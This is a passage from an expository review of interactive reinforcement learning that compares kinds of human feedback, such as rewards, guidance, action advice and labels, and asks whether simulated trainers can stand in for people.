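| 6,480 | Reward and guidance | 31 minutes | 201 | 43 |

Guidance saved more time in the larger version of the task, but each row is the average of only three sessions, and one of the researchers did all the training. The guided robot also received more information, since the trainer gave it rewards plus about 44 guidance messages in the smaller task and 114 in the larger one. The study provides good evidence that adding a second kind of input helps, but it can't show that the same input works better in one channel than in another.

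The study also shows that adding guidance can change the feedback a robot receives. The trainer followed the same script with and without guidance, commenting on the first 20 actions and after that only on mistakes and the five actions following each one. Without guidance, the robot received mostly blame, and its rewards added up to −45 in the smaller task and −75 in the larger one. With guidance, it made fewer mistakes and received mostly praise, and the totals were +17 and +58.

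### Judging or advising

Krening and Feigh (*Newtonian Action Advice*, 2018) had people train one agent by judging its moves and another by telling it what to do. The task was to find an injured person in a simulated building and bring them to the exit while avoiding radiation. The first agent used Policy Shaping, the method behind Advise. The second immediately followed spoken advice such as "go right" and kept following it for a set time (the researchers suggest two to eight seconds). It also stored the advice for every state it passed through and followed it again on later visits, unless the trainer gave new advice there.

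In the corridor, a single "go Right" instruction given in cell 1 and lasting three moves would take this agent to the goal and determine its choice in all three cells. Labeling the same first move "right" afterward would affect only its choice in cell 1.

The advice-taking agent could learn faster with less instruction. People found it less frustrating and more intelligent. They also found it clearer about how it used their input, quicker to use it, and better at doing the task as they intended. Krening and Feigh argue that such reactions matter as much as learning speed, since a frustrated person is unlikely to go on teaching. They had also found that people get frustrated when an agent follows advice only some of the time, because it seems to be ignoring them. Many of the methods tested by Knox and Stone, and by Griffith and colleagues, are designed to follow advice only some of the time.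 The follow-up paper *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* cites an earlier result that quick responses and obedience to advice were closely related to people's satisfaction with teaching.

The two agents differed in what people said to them, how long each remark lasted and how reliably the agent obeyed. Any of these differences could explain the result. The more obedient agent never overrules its trainer in a state where it has advice, and Krening and Feigh accept that it may end up with less reward because it does the task the trainer's way.

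*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of the trainers. Of 20 participants with no knowledge of machine learning, ten judged the agent's last action and ten recommended its next one. Those who recommended actions were more accurate, kept helping for longer and gave more advice per episode. They also rated the agent as better at following their advice.

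Action advice was more accurate, even though judging might be expected to be easier because the trainer only has to recognise a good move after seeing its result. The difference may reflect how people use praise. Some people in Ho and colleagues' experiments seemed to use "good" to mean "permitted", which would count as an error if the word has to mean "the best action". An instruction leaves less room for such differences in meaning. With only ten people per group, though, a few unusual trainers could have greatly affected the averages.

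Advice can also carry more information than evaluation. Bignold and colleagues note that naming one of eight actions provides three bits, while "correct" or "incorrect" provides one. In Griffith and colleagues' experiments, all four methods received the same "right" and "wrong" labels, so the differences in results came from how the algorithms used them. Bignold and colleagues instead interpret those results as a difference in information, describing Advise as a method in which the trainer recommends actions.

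### Comparisons in larger systems

The experiments with fixed feedback used tasks that a table or a simple linear function could handle. Among studies with large neural networks, the comparison of DPO with PPO in language models has a similar design. Both methods learned from the same human comparisons, and people preferred DPO's summaries. But PPO also learned from responses it generated during training, so the methods differed in what they learned from as well as in how they used the feedback.

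Experiments with the robot system HIL-SERL gave almost the opposite result. Learning from reward with the help of people's corrections worked far better than training the policy to imitate those corrections. But HIL-SERL also used a reward signal for finished tasks, which the imitation method did not.

*Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) compared two kinds of feedback, both used to learn part of the agent's reward. The agents learned a repertoire of behaviours, such as running and hopping, without a task reward. One method used comparisons between clips, and the other used labels that sorted clips into kinds of behaviour or marked them as irrelevant. In a simple navigation task, each kind of behaviour meant travelling to a different sector of a room. Agents trained on comparisons covered the sectors much less well once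 there were four or more. Agents trained on labels still covered them evenly when there were 16.

Hussonnois and colleagues explain this with a short calculation. Suppose half of all clips are irrelevant and the rest are spread evenly over the relevant kinds of behaviour. A label then identifies a relevant behaviour half the time, however many kinds there are. A comparison meant to teach one chosen kind is useful only if one clip shows that kind and the other doesn't, which happens about 22 per cent of the time with four kinds and 6 per cent with sixteen. A designer who picks the channel first and then uses comparisons out of habit could therefore lose more by using comparisons than they gained from the choice of channel.

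### Can a program stand in for a trainer?

Griffith and colleagues' trainer labelled moves at a constant rate throughout training, and its mistakes were independent of one another. Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* that models of people as noisy but unbiased judges are too simple, and that researchers need more realistic ones.

Unlike a program with a fixed L and C, Sophie's trainers changed how they gave feedback over time. Thomaz and colleagues found that many of them tried attaching rewards to objects early on, but gave up when they saw no special effect. Trainers also gave more feedback as they saw Sophie improve, although Q-learning benefits most from early feedback.

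Hussonnois and colleagues compared a simulated trainer with human ones. Most of their experiments used a program that labelled clips according to a hand-written reward. For one navigation task with four kinds of behaviour, they also labelled 400 clips themselves, in about 20 minutes. Their labels disagreed with the program's 30 per cent of the time, partly because the program chose its labels with some randomness. They thought the more important reason was that people often accepted a path that ended just outside the target area, while the program rejected it.

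The disagreement did little harm here, as the behaviours learned from both sets of labels looked much alike. In the researchers' simulations, making 10 per cent of labels wrong also had little effect, while making more than half wrong clearly reduced performance before further training. But the researchers did this labelling themselves, and they knew exactly what the program was designed to detect. Labels from people who had only a short explanation of the task might differ more from the program's.

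The ranking of methods also depends on the kind of mistakes in the feedback. A person who accepts near misses will accept the same ones repeatedly, which does more harm in Advise than in action biasing. Generous praise does the most harm in reward shaping. Testing with feedback from a program hides both weaknesses if the program makes rare, independent mistakes and praises only correct moves. It can also make a method look worse than it is, since Cederborg and colleagues found that agents sometimes learned better from people's labels than from a program's.

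Knox and Stone avoided some of these problems by using feedback from real people, but they had recorded it in advance. Recorded feedback treats every method alike and allows thousands of runs with different weights, too many for a live trainer to sit through, but nobody could respond to what each agent did with the feedback. The 19 volunteers had watched TAMER agents, which never go back for more praise. A live trainer who saw an agent move back and forth between two cells might have started punishing it, as most trainers of far-sighted robots did in Knox and Stone's later experiments. Recorded feedback may therefore make reward shaping look worse than it would with a trainer present, although punishment often failed to remove the rewarding loops.
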